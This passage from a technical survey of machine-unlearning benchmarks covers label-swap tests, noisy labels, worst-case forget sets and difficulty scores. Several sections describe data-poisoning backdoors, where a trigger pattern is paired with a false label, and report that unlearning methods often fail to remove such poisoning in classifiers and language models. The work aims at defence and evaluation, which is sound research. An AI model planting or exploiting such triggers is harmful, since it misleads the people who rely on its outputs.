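Here $C_{A,B}$ is the number of images of class $A$ that the model assigns to class $B$, and $|S_A|$ is the number of test images of class $A$. A cat image that the model classifies as a frog does not count, since the swap did not cause that mistake. The targeted error measures memorisation when computed on the swapped training images, and whether the confusion has spread when computed on new images.

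In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the forget set contained half the cat images and half the dog images in the training set, 4,000 in total. The table gives the number of confused images and the results of fine-tuning only the last layers of a 110-layer network on the retain set.

| Model | Swapped training images confused (of 4,000) | New cats and dogs confused (of 2,000) | Error on all new images (%) |
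|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 | 927 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuning, last 10 layers | 1,226 | 335 | 10.2 |
| Fine-tuning, last 50 layers | 569 | 229 | 9.3 |
| Retrained reference | 390 | 184 | 9.3 |

Retraining changed the predicted label for about two thirds of the forget set, compared with about one in twenty deleted images after a random deletion from CIFAR-10. The retrained network still confuses some cats and dogs because they look alike, so zero confusion would be the wrong target here.

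Goel and colleagues compared this test with three other deletion rules, using forget sets of the same size. When they deleted a whole class, retraining only the last layer looked like complete forgetting. When they deleted examples at random, a network with one retrained layer scored almost the same as a network with ten. Deleting randomly mislabelled images did reveal leftover memorisation, but they judged its effect on new images too weak to rank the methods. Only the label-swap test separated the weaker methods from the stronger ones on every measure.

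It also needed less data. Swapping labels in 5% of the training set was enough to measure confusion on new images, whereas random deletion had to remove about half the training set before error on new images showed a clear trend. Part of this advantage comes from swapping cats and dogs, the most similar pair of classes in CIFAR-10. Swaps between less similar classes, such as frogs and horses, caused much less confusion.

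The test also requires a method to learn to tell the two classes apart. With half the labels in each class swapped, the original model gets no information about which animals are cats, and it confuses the classes on nearly half of new images. The retrained reference can distinguish them because all its labels are correct. A method that only erases the swapped images cannot learn this, so Goel and colleagues expect methods that never use the retain set to do badly.

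### Resolving confusion in the SCRUB paper

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, used the swap as one of three tasks for their method, SCRUB. They argue that the meaning of forgetting depends on the purpose. They want the model to mislabel the forget set as often as possible when the purpose is to remove a bias, but only as often as a retrained model would when it is to protect privacy. To resolve confusion, they want the model to make as few mistakes as possible on new images of the two affected classes.

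Their training set had only 500 images, 100 from each of five CIFAR-10 classes, and they swapped the labels of 50 images in each of two classes. The table shows the error of two kinds of network on new images from those two classes, averaged over three runs.

| Model | ResNet error (%) | All-CNN error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.0 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.0 | 43.7 |
| SCRUB | 19.0 | 26.0 |
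| Retrained reference | 24.0 | 19.0 |

On the ResNet, SCRUB made fewer mistakes than the retrained reference. This is a success if the goal is to repair the classifier, but not if the goal is to match the reference. The gap is small given that there were only three runs, and on the second network SCRUB made more mistakes than the reference. Fine-tuning barely helped on either network, although it worked well in Goel and colleagues' much larger experiment. The retain set here had only 400 images, which may have been too few for fine-tuning to work.

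### When only some of the bad data is found

In both of these tests, the forget set contains every wrong label. In practice, a company might check a random sample of its data by hand and find only a fraction of the errors. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, made this the central problem. If $S_m$ is the set of all manipulated examples and $D_f$ the part that someone has found, the identified share is

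$$\alpha=\frac{|D_f|}{|S_m|}.$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the retain set still contains bad examples, and a model retrained on it can learn the same fault, so the retrained model is no longer a sound target for unlearning. Goel and colleagues instead measure accuracy on new inputs of the affected kind and compare it with that of a model trained without any of the manipulated data, which they can train because they planted the errors themselves.

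On CIFAR-10, they tested the swap of cat and dog labels and a poisoning attack, in which someone deliberately corrupts the training data. For the attack, they added a small visual pattern, called a trigger, to 500 training images and gave them all the same false label, so the model learned to assign that label to any image with the trigger.

Retraining helped more with the swapped labels as the researchers identified a larger share of them. With the poisoned images, it did not help at all until they had identified at least 80%. The vote among 100 images suggests a reason for the difference. Mislabelled cats compete with correctly labelled cats, so each deletion shifts the balance. But no clean image has the trigger, so however many poisoned images the researchers delete, all the remaining images with the trigger carry the false label. Even after they delete 80%, 100 of these images remain.

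On the poisoned data, selective synaptic dampening (SSD) did much better than retraining. SSD shrinks the parameters that matter far more for the forget set than for the retain set. It removed the trigger's effect with only 10% of the poisoned images identified, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by about nine percentage points on average. It failed completely on the swapped labels. The likely reason, according to Goel and colleagues, is that a few parameters were hundreds of times more important for the poisoned images than for the retain set, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread more evenly across the parameters.

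When 10% of the corrupted data had been identified, the retrained reference model still responded to the trigger. A benchmark that scored methods by their distance from that model would therefore have penalised SSD for removing the trigger's effect.

The number of labels also matters. On medical scans with only two possible labels, SCRUB removed the effect of the poison even when much of it was unidentified. Moving the model away from the wrong label moved it toward the right one, so SCRUB was in effect correcting labels. With ten labels, moving the model away from an incorrect "cat" label still leaves nine other possibilities.

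Choosing a method's settings is also harder than usual. The settings with the best overall accuracy may leave the fault in place if it affects few inputs, and the correct labels for the deleted examples may be unknown. Goel and colleagues therefore scored settings by averaging overall accuracy with the share of the forget set whose predicted label had changed.

Later work keeps the distinction between the two targets. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats that retraining on the remaining data is not the gold standard here, and that the task gets harder as the identified share shrinks. Researchers have tried several ways around the problem:

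- **Gentler dampening.** Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, modified SSD and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.
- **Finding the rest first.** *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* starts from an input that the poisoned model gets wrong and traces which training examples are responsible. Retraining without those examples then removed the effect of three kinds of poisoning.
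- **Working without the training data.** Mozafari and colleagues make a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption and fine-tune the model on them, which makes the fault worse. They then move the parameters in the opposite direction.

The last method is a single subtraction:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{corrected}}=\mathbf{w}-\lambda\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{worse}}-\mathbf{w})$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_{\text{worse}}$ holds the parameters after the extra fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. For a trigger, Mozafari and colleagues choose the smallest $\lambda$ at which the attack works on no more than 1% of the new examples. They report that this nearly eliminated the triggers' effect and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. Their method uses no forget set, so a benchmark that always supplies one cannot represent the situation the method was designed for.

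### Knowing all the poisoned data is not enough

Unlearning can fail even when every corrupted example has been identified. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods the complete set of poisoned examples. Even with a fairly generous computing budget, no method removed the effects of every type of poisoning tested, in either image classifiers or language models. Retraining would have worked because it leaves out the poisoned examples, so the problem here is the unlearning methods themselves, unlike in the corrective tests, where retraining also failed.

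*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark for deep networks, also assumes that the model's owner has found all the bad data. One method maintained accuracy on new images when it had to unlearn 2,500 CIFAR-10 images with flipped labels, but not when it had to unlearn 5,000. Across flipped labels and triggers, success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack, so a good result on one kind of corruption is weak evidence about another.

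Pawelczyk and colleagues consider the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set unpredictable if the set contains examples that the original model got wrong. An engineer who collects the images a model got wrong and asks to have them removed creates this kind of forget set. Some of the images will be mislabeled, and others will be correctly labeled but difficult.

### Unlearning noisy labels in 2026

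*Forget or Fine-tune?* (de Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of methods for ordinary labelling errors. It tests five methods on several kinds of wrong label but measures only accuracy on new images and running time, so its results do not show whether the deleted images left traces in the model.

Their real-world test used Food-101N, which has 310,009 food photos in 101 classes, with an estimated 20% of the labels wrong. They used the dataset's list of suspected errors as the forget set. MUNBa, the only method here not mentioned earlier, searches for updates that balance forgetting against retention.

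| Model | Accuracy on new photos (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3 | – |
| Retrained reference | 74.2 | 422 |
| Random relabelling | 73.1 | 41 |
| SalUn | 72.9 | 45 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.8 | 36 |
| MUNBa | 72.8 | 91 |
| Gradient ascent | 71.2 | 9 |

Random relabelling recovered about 62% of the accuracy that retraining gained, in a tenth of the time. Gradient ascent had almost no effect. Each figure comes from a single run, so the ranking of the middle four methods is unreliable.

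The kind of error somewhat affected the ranking. When 40% noise on CIFAR-10 consisted of mix-ups between similar classes, fine-tuning reached 92.8%, compared with 93.3% for retraining and 89.4% for the original model. Random relabelling and SalUn did best when the chance of a wrong label depended on the individual image, as it does when people mislabel confusing photos. MUNBa was clearly ahead only when the researchers randomised 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels.

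Random labels can repair a model damaged by wrong ones because they are spread across all the classes. In the example with 100 dog photos, suppose there are ten possible labels and the engineer randomly relabels all 60 mislabelled photos. Each label then gets about six of them, so about 46 photos are labelled "dog" and about six have each of the other labels. But if the engineer has identified only 15 of the mislabelled photos, "cat" is still the most common label, with about 46 photos to 41 for "dog". Random relabelling has much the same effect as deletion and is less powerful than correction.

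The same technique lowers accuracy when the deleted labels were correct. Li and Ghosh (2023), in *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, train the model again on each deleted image with every label except its own. On MNIST's handwritten digits, retraining without 600 deleted images left accuracy practically unchanged at 99.1%, while their method lowered it to 97.0%. Their method adds nine wrong labels per image and de Santana and Cordeiro's adds one random label, so the effect sizes are not comparable. Still, a benchmark that deletes only correctly labelled data is a poor guide to how well random relabelling can clean up a noisy dataset.

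De Santana and Cordeiro also varied the share of wrong labels that they identified, from 25% to 100%. Accuracy rose steadily with that share for all three methods in this test, and even partial deletion helped substantially. These results agree with the earlier ones for swapped labels but differ from those for triggers. They did not test the effect of mistaking correct labels for wrong ones, which will happen in any real search for errors.

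Retraining lowered accuracy in one of De Santana and Cordeiro's experiments. They replaced some CIFAR-10 training images with CIFAR-100 images, which belong to none of the ten classes, and gave them arbitrary labels. With 60% of the images replaced, the original model scored 95.1% on new images, while a model retrained without the replacements scored 91.0%. They think the foreign images still helped the network learn useful features. Gradient ascent, the method that changed the model least, had the highest accuracy when they replaced 30% of the images.

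These figures need replication, because the original model scored exactly the same with 30% and with 60% of the images replaced, although the second training set had far fewer genuine CIFAR-10 images. If the result holds, accuracy alone would be a reason to leave the replacement images in. Relabeling cannot fix them, because none of the ten labels is right.

### What one strange example can cost

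A wrong label can also make unlearning slower. In *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) prove results about two kinds of forget set. In-distribution examples come from the same population as the test data, while out-of-distribution examples can be anything, including corrupted records. A photo of a dog labeled "cat" is out-of-distribution, even if the photo itself is ordinary.

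Their basic method starts from the original parameters, runs gradient descent on the retain set until it is close to the new minimum, and adds a little random noise to hide the remaining difference. The work depends on how far the parameters have to travel. If no example's gradient is longer than $R$, the time to unlearn $m$ of $n$ examples grows no faster than

$$nd\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{Rm}{n}\Big)^2\right),$$

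where $d$ is the number of parameters, $\varepsilon$ sets how closely the unlearned model must match retraining, and $\alpha$ is now the error that the user will tolerate on new data. Because of the logarithm, deleting more examples adds little time.

For in-distribution data, the method can delete a number of examples proportional to $n\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $n is the size of the dataset and $\alpha$ is the error tolerance. For a given tolerance, this is a constant fraction of the dataset regardless of how many parameters the model has, whereas earlier guarantees covered fewer deletions as models grew. Cutting the tolerance to a quarter halves the number of examples the method can delete.

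"In-distribution" does not mean "random" here. Allouah and colleagues draw the training set from the population and then let an adversary choose the most harmful subset to delete. The quantity they limit is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{D_f\subset D,\ |D_f|\le m}\mathcal{L}\big(U(A(D),D_f)\big)-\mathcal{L}_\star\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the expected loss on new data and $\mathcal{L}_\star$ is the lowest loss that any model of this type can reach. The maximum covers every forget set of up to $m$ examples, including a whole class or all the books by members of a writers' guild. Their experiment on this case was easier than the theorem, since it deleted examples at random.

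The guarantee on time fails for out-of-distribution data when the gradients are unbounded. Suppose the model is a single number that minimises the squared distance to 1,000 salaries, which is their average. If 999 of the salaries average \$40,000 and the last was wrongly entered as \$40 billion, the original model is about \$40 million. After the faulty record is deleted, gradient descent has to move the model from about \$40 million down to \$40,000, whereas retraining from zero only has to move it up by \$40,000. Allouah and colleagues prove that one example can put the original model arbitrarily far from the retrained one, so unlearning can take longer than retraining.

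A wrong label in a classifier is usually less dangerous than a huge faulty measurement. In logistic regression, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on one example is never longer than the example's feature vector, whatever its label. A mislabeled image with ordinary features therefore has a limited effect on the parameters, but a huge faulty measurement can have a large effect because it makes the feature vector longer.

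Allouah and colleagues address this problem by changing the original training. At every step, they discard the largest and smallest gradient values for each parameter and average the rest, so a few extreme examples cannot change the model much. Unlearning then takes a predictable time even for corrupted data, and a constant fraction of the dataset can again be deleted. In a linear regression with 1,000 examples and shifted labels in the forget set, unlearning could take ten times as long after ordinary training as after this robust training.

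The developer has to use the robust training before anyone knows which examples are bad, and the theorem still assumes that the later request includes all of them. The proofs for robust training also require a loss with a single minimum, so they do not cover the deep networks in the other experiments.

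## Forget sets chosen because they are hard to unlearn

Researchers build some forget sets to find out where unlearning methods fail, rather than to model real requests such as deleting a person's photos or removing a batch of wrong labels. They have found difficult sets by searching for them directly, ranking examples on measured properties, and tracing which parts of a model produce each answer.

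These approaches pick very different examples because "hard to unlearn" can mean that a model still performs well on the deleted examples after unlearning, or that the unlearned model ends up far from the retrained reference. An example that is hard in one sense can be easy in the other.

### Searching for the worst case

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, turned the choice of forget set into an optimisation problem. They give every training example $i$ a switch $c_i$, which is 1 if the example is in the forget set and 0 if it is not. They then solve two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem unlearns a candidate forget set:

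$$\mathbf{w}_u(c)=\arg\min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \sum_i(1-c_i)\,\ell_i(\mathbf{w})-\sum_i c_i\,\ell_i(\mathbf{w})$$

Here $\ell_i(\mathbf{w})$ is the loss on example $i$ for a model with parameters $\mathbf{w}$. Minimising this expression lowers the loss on the retained examples and raises it on the forgotten ones. The outer problem chooses the $m$ examples whose loss stays lowest after that treatment:

$$\min_{c}\ \sum_i c_i\,\ell_i(\mathbf{w}_u(c))+\gamma\lVert c\rVert^2\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_i c_i=m$$

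The term with $\gamma$ keeps the search stable.

There are too many possible forget sets to try them all, so Fan and colleagues let each switch $c_i$ take any value between 0 and 1 and adjust the switches gradually. Changing a switch also changes the unlearned model, which complicates the adjustment, so they use only the sign of each slope in the inner training steps. A tiny change in a switch almost never changes a sign, so they can treat the unlearned model as fixed while they adjust the switches. The slope of the outer objective with respect to $c_i$ is then $\ell_i(\mathbf{w}_u)+2\gamma c_i$, so the search tends to select examples that the unlearned model still fits well.

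They applied this to 10% of CIFAR-10. They also reversed the outer objective to find an "easiest" set, where the loss rises the most. The table shows each method's average gap from the retrained reference, in percentage points, across forget-set error, a membership score, and accuracy on retained and new images.

| Method | Random set | "Worst-case" set | "Easiest" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.0 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
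| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 4.4 | 0.1 | 27.2 |
| Random relabelling | 4.4 | 24.9 | 11.4 |
| SalUn | 1.9 | 24.5 | 11.9 |

The model retrained without the forget set misclassified 5.3% of the random set, 43.2% of the easiest set, and none of the worst-case set. A membership inference attack labelled nearly every worst-case image as training data for that model, although it had not been trained on any of them. Fan and colleagues suggest that this casts doubt on retraining as the definition of exact unlearning. A simpler explanation is that these images had little influence of their own, because the network learned the same things from the other 90% of the data.

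The result for last-layer fine-tuning supports this explanation. The method barely changes the model, which still classified 99.98% of the forgotten images correctly after a random deletion, close to the do-nothing baseline. Yet on the worst-case set, this method came closer to the reference than the other eight in the comparison, so a benchmark made only of such sets would rank an almost unchanged model first.

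The worst-case set exposes a weakness in relabelling. SalUn got only about 1% of the forgotten images wrong, but the membership attack labelled 96% of them as unseen, compared with 0% for the reference. A retrained network is very confident about such typical images, and relabelling probably removes that confidence. SalUn's accuracy on the forgotten images would not have revealed that it forgot far too much.

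Fan and colleagues also value worst-case sets for their consistency. SCRUB's error on the forgotten images averaged 12.4% over ten random forget sets, with a standard deviation of 19.8, while on worst-case sets it stayed at about 0.01%. But an error rate that close to zero has little room to vary, so this consistency doesn't necessarily make the test more informative.

### What the search selects

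The selected images are easy to learn. The network's predictions for them have low entropy, meaning it puts nearly all the probability on one label. When the task was to predict whether someone in a CelebA photo is blond, blonde women made up a large share of the worst-case set. Blond hair correlates with being a woman in CelebA, so the network can classify these photos without relying much on any one of them.

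The examples outside the worst-case set are correspondingly valuable. Networks that Fan and colleagues trained on only these examples did about as well as networks trained on "coresets", small subsets that other researchers' methods select as sufficient for training. On CIFAR-100, networks trained without the worst-case 5% or 10% of the data were more accurate than networks trained on the full dataset. On CIFAR-10, the search found a set containing 34% of the training data, and a network retrained without that set still classified every example in it correctly.

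Worst-case sets also transfer between models. A set found with one network was still harder than a random set, by the same measure, when the researchers retrained a network with a different architecture.

The search can also be applied to whole classes. Fan and colleagues selected 10% of the ImageNet classes and deleted 90% of the photos in each. The retrained network got 73% of the deleted photos wrong when the classes were random, but only 46% wrong when they were selected using the search. Most of the classes found by the search were animals and insects. After unlearning by random relabelling, the network got almost all of these photos wrong, and its accuracy on the retained data fell to 40%, compared with 67% for the retrained network.

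In another test, they tried to stop an image generator from producing ten of 100 combinations of object and style. After unlearning ten random combinations, the generator no longer produced them accurately. After unlearning the ten combinations found by the search, it still produced pictures such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh. The evidence for this is a set of sample pictures.

### Entanglement

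In the same year, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, started from properties of the data that people can interpret. They define difficulty by the distance from the retrained reference, which they measure with a "tug-of-war" score:

$$\mathrm{ToW}=(1-\Delta_f)(1-\Delta_r)(1-\Delta_t)$$

Here $\Delta_f$, $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_t$ are the differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set, the retain set and the test set. A perfect match scores 1, and a lower score means the forget set is harder for that method to unlearn.

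The first property is entanglement, the degree to which a model represents the forget set and the retain set in the same way. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the network's internal representation of image $i$, and $\mu_f$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu$ are the average representations of the forget set, the retain set and all the training data, the entanglement score is

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\mu_r\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}\lVert\mathbf{h}_j-\mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

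The score is high when both sets are widely spread but have nearly the same average.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by their distance from the overall average and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, the three sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse as entanglement rose, and random relabelling and SalUn did very badly on the most entangled set. This is probably because a forgotten image and a retained image can have almost the same representation, so training the network to call a forgotten dog a truck also makes it call a similar retained dog a truck.

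The formula has a surprising consequence for random deletion. The average of a random forget set differs from the overall average only by sampling error, so with $m$ of $n$ images its score is about

$$\frac{4m}{1-m/n}.$$

For a random forget set of 3,000 out of 50,000 images, the entanglement score is nearly 13,000, about eight times that of the most entangled set in the experiment. A random deletion therefore requires only a small change to the model, but a crude method can easily harm performance on the retained data when making that change. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) likewise links the harm gradient ascent can cause with the strong statistical dependence between a random forget set and the rest of the data.

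The score grows with the size of the forget set, so it is only useful for comparing sets of the same size. Sorting images by distance from the average may also change which classes each set contains or how many of its images are unusual, so entanglement may not explain the whole trend.

### Memorisation

The second property is memorisation. Feldman and Zhang's score measures it as the drop in a model's chance of classifying an example correctly when that example is left out of training. Zhao and colleagues formed three forget sets from the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 with the highest, and the 3,000 with scores closest to 0.5.

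For most methods, unlearning got harder as memorisation rose. This follows partly from the definition, since the original and retrained models differ most on highly memorised images.

Random relabelling and SalUn showed the opposite trend. They greatly reduce accuracy on the forgotten images, which is right for highly memorised images but wrong for typical ones. On CIFAR-10, SalUn was best on the most memorised images, fine-tuning was best on the middle set, and several methods did well on the least memorised set.

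Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed RUM, which splits the forget set into parts with similar memorisation scores and unlearns them one after another. They tested it on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each of three memorisation levels. To check whether any gain came from grouping by memorisation, they also split the images into three random parts. L1-sparse is fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero, and NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with fine-tuning on the retain set. The table gives the ToW scores.

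| Method | All at once | Three random parts | Three parts by memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| L1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorised images alone, fine-tuning for the middle ones and using SalUn for the most memorised. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best choice for all three parts, and splitting the forget set raised its score from 0.861 to 0.921.

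Splitting the forget set helps SalUn because the first step makes the model forget typical images too much, and the later steps repair this. The order of the steps can also affect privacy. SalUn's membership score was 0.03 from the reference when it started with the least memorised images and 0.22 from it when it started with the most memorised.

This forget set contained equal numbers of images from the two extremes and the middle, which suits a method that treats each group differently. A random forget set has mostly typical images, so splitting it may help less. Fine-tuning three times also takes longer than fine-tuning once, although leaving typical images alone saves time.

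### Later tests of the memorisation result

Memorisation scores take many training runs to compute, and *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) lists this among RUM's limitations. Zhao and colleagues had already obtained similar results with a substitute that needs less computation, the network's average confidence in the correct label over training. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) tested this and other substitutes.

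Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, supplied some theory. They compute a "privacy loss" for each example from the lengths of its gradients during training. This limits how much the distribution of trained models can change when that example is left out. For training with added random noise, they prove that fine-tuning can unlearn one example in

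$$k\ \ge\ A\ln\frac{BP+C}{\Delta}$$

steps, where $P$ is its privacy loss, $\Delta$ depends on how close the match has to be, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ do not depend on the example. The logarithm means that even an example with a large privacy loss needs only moderately more steps.

In experiments by Sepahvand and colleagues, forget sets with a higher average privacy loss took longer to unlearn, even with ordinary training without added noise. The hardest sets by this measure also took longer to unlearn than the hardest sets by average confidence. The experiments tested fine-tuning and L1-sparse, so they do not show that the same examples would be hard to unlearn with relabelling methods. The theorem also covers only one example at a time, and the researchers found that existing bounds for whole forget sets were too loose to distinguish easy sets from hard ones.

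*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) applied RUM to transformers, a different kind of image network that usually starts from a pretrained model. Splitting still helped, raising the ToW of NegGrad+ on CIFAR-100 from 0.85 to 0.98 for one transformer and from 0.89 to 0.93 for another. But the methods did not rank in the same order as they had on earlier networks.

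Pretraining can also make forget sets much easier to unlearn, even when they were chosen to be hard. When the researchers used the confidence measure to choose CIFAR-10 images at three levels of memorisation, a conventional network retrained without those images classified 50% of them correctly, compared with 94% for a pretrained transformer. Benchmark designers therefore cannot assume that the same selection rule produces the same difficulty in every model.

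For language models, *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) found that memorisation correlated only weakly with the difficulty of unlearning texts that appeared once in training, but strongly for texts that appeared many times.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the image studies. They slightly disturb a model's parameters at random and measure how much the probability of a text changes:

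$$\mathrm{MRD}=\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol\delta}\sum_t\frac{P_t(\mathbf{w})-P_t(\mathbf{w}+\boldsymbol\delta)}{P_t(\mathbf{w})}\right|$$

Here $P_t$ is the log-probability of the $t$-th word and $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the random disturbance. A small value means the text is hard to unlearn. Frequent and highly probable texts were harder to unlearn than texts with rare words.

The disagreement comes largely from how success is defined. Feng and colleagues count the updates needed until the model can no longer reproduce the text well, but they don't compare the result with a model retrained without that text. Common phrases take many updates to suppress, yet suppressing them may be unnecessary because a retrained model would probably still assign them high probability.

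### Difficulty scores from a model's circuits

In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (January 2026) looked inside language models, before any unlearning took place, for signs of how hard it would be. A "circuit" is the set of connections between a model's components that matter most for a particular answer. The researchers found each circuit by estimating how much the answer would change if they altered the signal along each connection.

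They begin with a version of Fan and colleagues' two-level search, which finds some texts whose loss rises a lot after unlearning and others whose loss stays low. These supply an "easy" circuit and a "hard" circuit for comparison. If $s_E$ and $s_H$ measure how similar a text's circuit is to each of them, its difficulty score is

$$\mathrm{CUD}=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

A text with $s_E=0.8$ and $s_H=0.6$ scores $0.2/0.6$, or about 0.33, so it is on the easy side.

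Cheng and colleagues used the score to build easier and harder versions of the forget set in TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The table shows unlearning efficacy, which rises as the model's answers move further from the correct ones and was 22.0 for the original model. GradDiff is the language-model counterpart of NegGrad+, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words to be forgotten.

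| Method | Easy set | Default set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Average | 61.1 | 57.8 | 43.7 |

The hard set lowered the average by 14.1 points and the easy set raised it by 3.3. The four methods ranked in the same order on all three sets, although NPO's lead over GradDiff shrank from 10.6 points on the default set to 2.5 on the hard one. The hard set also did more damage to performance on retained data, lowering the average score from 66.7 to 64.3.

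Texts that were easy to unlearn relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, while hard texts relied more on connections near the output. Processing of hard texts was also spread over more of the rarely used connections, which may explain why changing a few connections is not enough to unlearn these texts. Difficulty scores had almost no correlation with text length (−0.02), so longer texts did not tend to be harder.

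These efficacy figures show that the hard answers are difficult to suppress, but they don't measure distance from a retrained model, so they don't show how much of that suppression retraining would have required. Tracing circuits also takes a lot of computation, and Cheng and colleagues recommend using the score for analysis before unlearning rather than repeatedly during it.

### The same word for different things

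The approaches disagree about which examples are hard because they measure different things.

| Source | What counts as hard | Which examples are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | The loss stays low after attempted unlearning | Typical, redundant images |
| Zhao and colleagues | The unlearned model is far from the reference | Entangled or highly memorised images |
| Sepahvand and colleagues | Fine-tuning takes many steps to approach the reference | Images with large gradients during training |
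| Feng and colleagues | Suppressing the text takes many updates | Frequent, highly probable texts |
| Cheng and colleagues | The circuit resembles those of texts that survived unlearning | Texts that rely on later layers |

We can check the contrast between the two 2024 image studies by calculating ToW, Zhao and colleagues' measure, from the average accuracies that Fan and colleagues report. Fine-tuning only the last layer scores about 1.00 on the worst-case set, 0.95 on the random set and 0.56 on the "easiest" set. Ordinary fine-tuning scores 0.95, 0.94 and 0.82. By this measure, both methods do best on the worst-case set and worst on the "easiest" set.

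The two studies agree that relabelling works badly on typical images, but the failure shows up in different measurements. SalUn's ToW on the worst-case set works out at 0.98, even though its membership score was 96 points from the reference. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026), SalUn also had a high ToW (0.96) after a 5% deletion from CIFAR-10, yet a membership attack on individual images scored 74%, compared with 50% for the retrained model. A forget set can therefore look easy only because the benchmark leaves out the measurement on which a method fails.

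The two scores for language models also give conflicting results. Cheng and colleagues compared their circuit score with a difficulty score based on Feng and colleagues' measure and found a correlation of −0.27. Texts that were harder by one score tended, if anything, to be slightly easier by the other. Changing the unlearning method inside the circuit search mattered less, since the scores from two methods had a correlation of 0.76.

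### When the worst case should count

One objection to these forget sets is that they may not resemble any request someone would send. A person or company seems unlikely to ask for the deletion of exactly the most redundant tenth of an image collection. Zhao and colleagues expect real forget sets to mix common and rare examples. Another drawback of planning for the worst case is that, as Sepahvand and colleagues point out, worst-case privacy analysis is too pessimistic for examples that have little effect on the model.

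One argument for testing on hard forget sets is that an unlearning guarantee has to cover requests nobody foresaw. Sepahvand and colleagues use a formal definition that requires the same closeness to retraining for every dataset and forget set. A single forget set on which a method fails, however unusual, disproves such a universal guarantee. Some requesters may also choose their deletions to lower the model's accuracy.

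How much the worst case should count depends on the claim. If a developer promises that a method will work for any deletion request, the method should be judged by its worst case. If a hospital is choosing a method to delete the records of patients who withdraw from a study, performance on such records should count for more. A method that fails only on an artificial mixture of the most typical scans could still be the hospital's best option.

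Passing a worst-case test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the search may have missed a harder forget set. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, for instance, builds its "adversarial" forget set with one fixed ranking of the examples, computed before unlearning. Several methods lost accuracy or forgot incompletely on that set, but another ranking might have exposed different failures.

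The search should also look for the kind of failure that the claim rules out. To test whether a method matches retraining, researchers would have to look for the forget set that maximises

$$\text{distance}\big(U(A(D),D,D_f),\ A(D_r)\big),$$

which means retraining a model for every candidate. Fan and colleagues' search avoids that expense, but it led to a set on which fine-tuning was only 1.4 points from the reference, when another set of the same size would have given a gap of 9.1.

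Limiting the candidates to plausible requests would reduce the computation needed for the search and answer much of the objection about realism. The ImageNet experiment already used a similar restriction, since its candidates were whole classes. A hospital could search among individual patients' records, and a publisher among authors, to find the most difficult request that someone might actually make.

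## Forget sets for language models

A developer who has to remove a song, a person or a topic from a language model has no list of the texts to delete, because the relevant text is scattered across the training data. Somebody has to turn the request into a set of texts before any unlearning method can run, whereas a hospital that has to delete a patient's scans can look up which files belong to that patient.

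### Requests do not match rows

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched large training collections for pop song lyrics. They measured coverage, the share of a song's words that belong to a run of at least $N$ words also found in the collection. For "Never Gonna Give You Up", coverage in one collection was 94% with $N = 5$ and 56% with $N = 25$. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics pages, the song's lines appear in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob, a programming answer that uses them as filler text, and a sandwich review.

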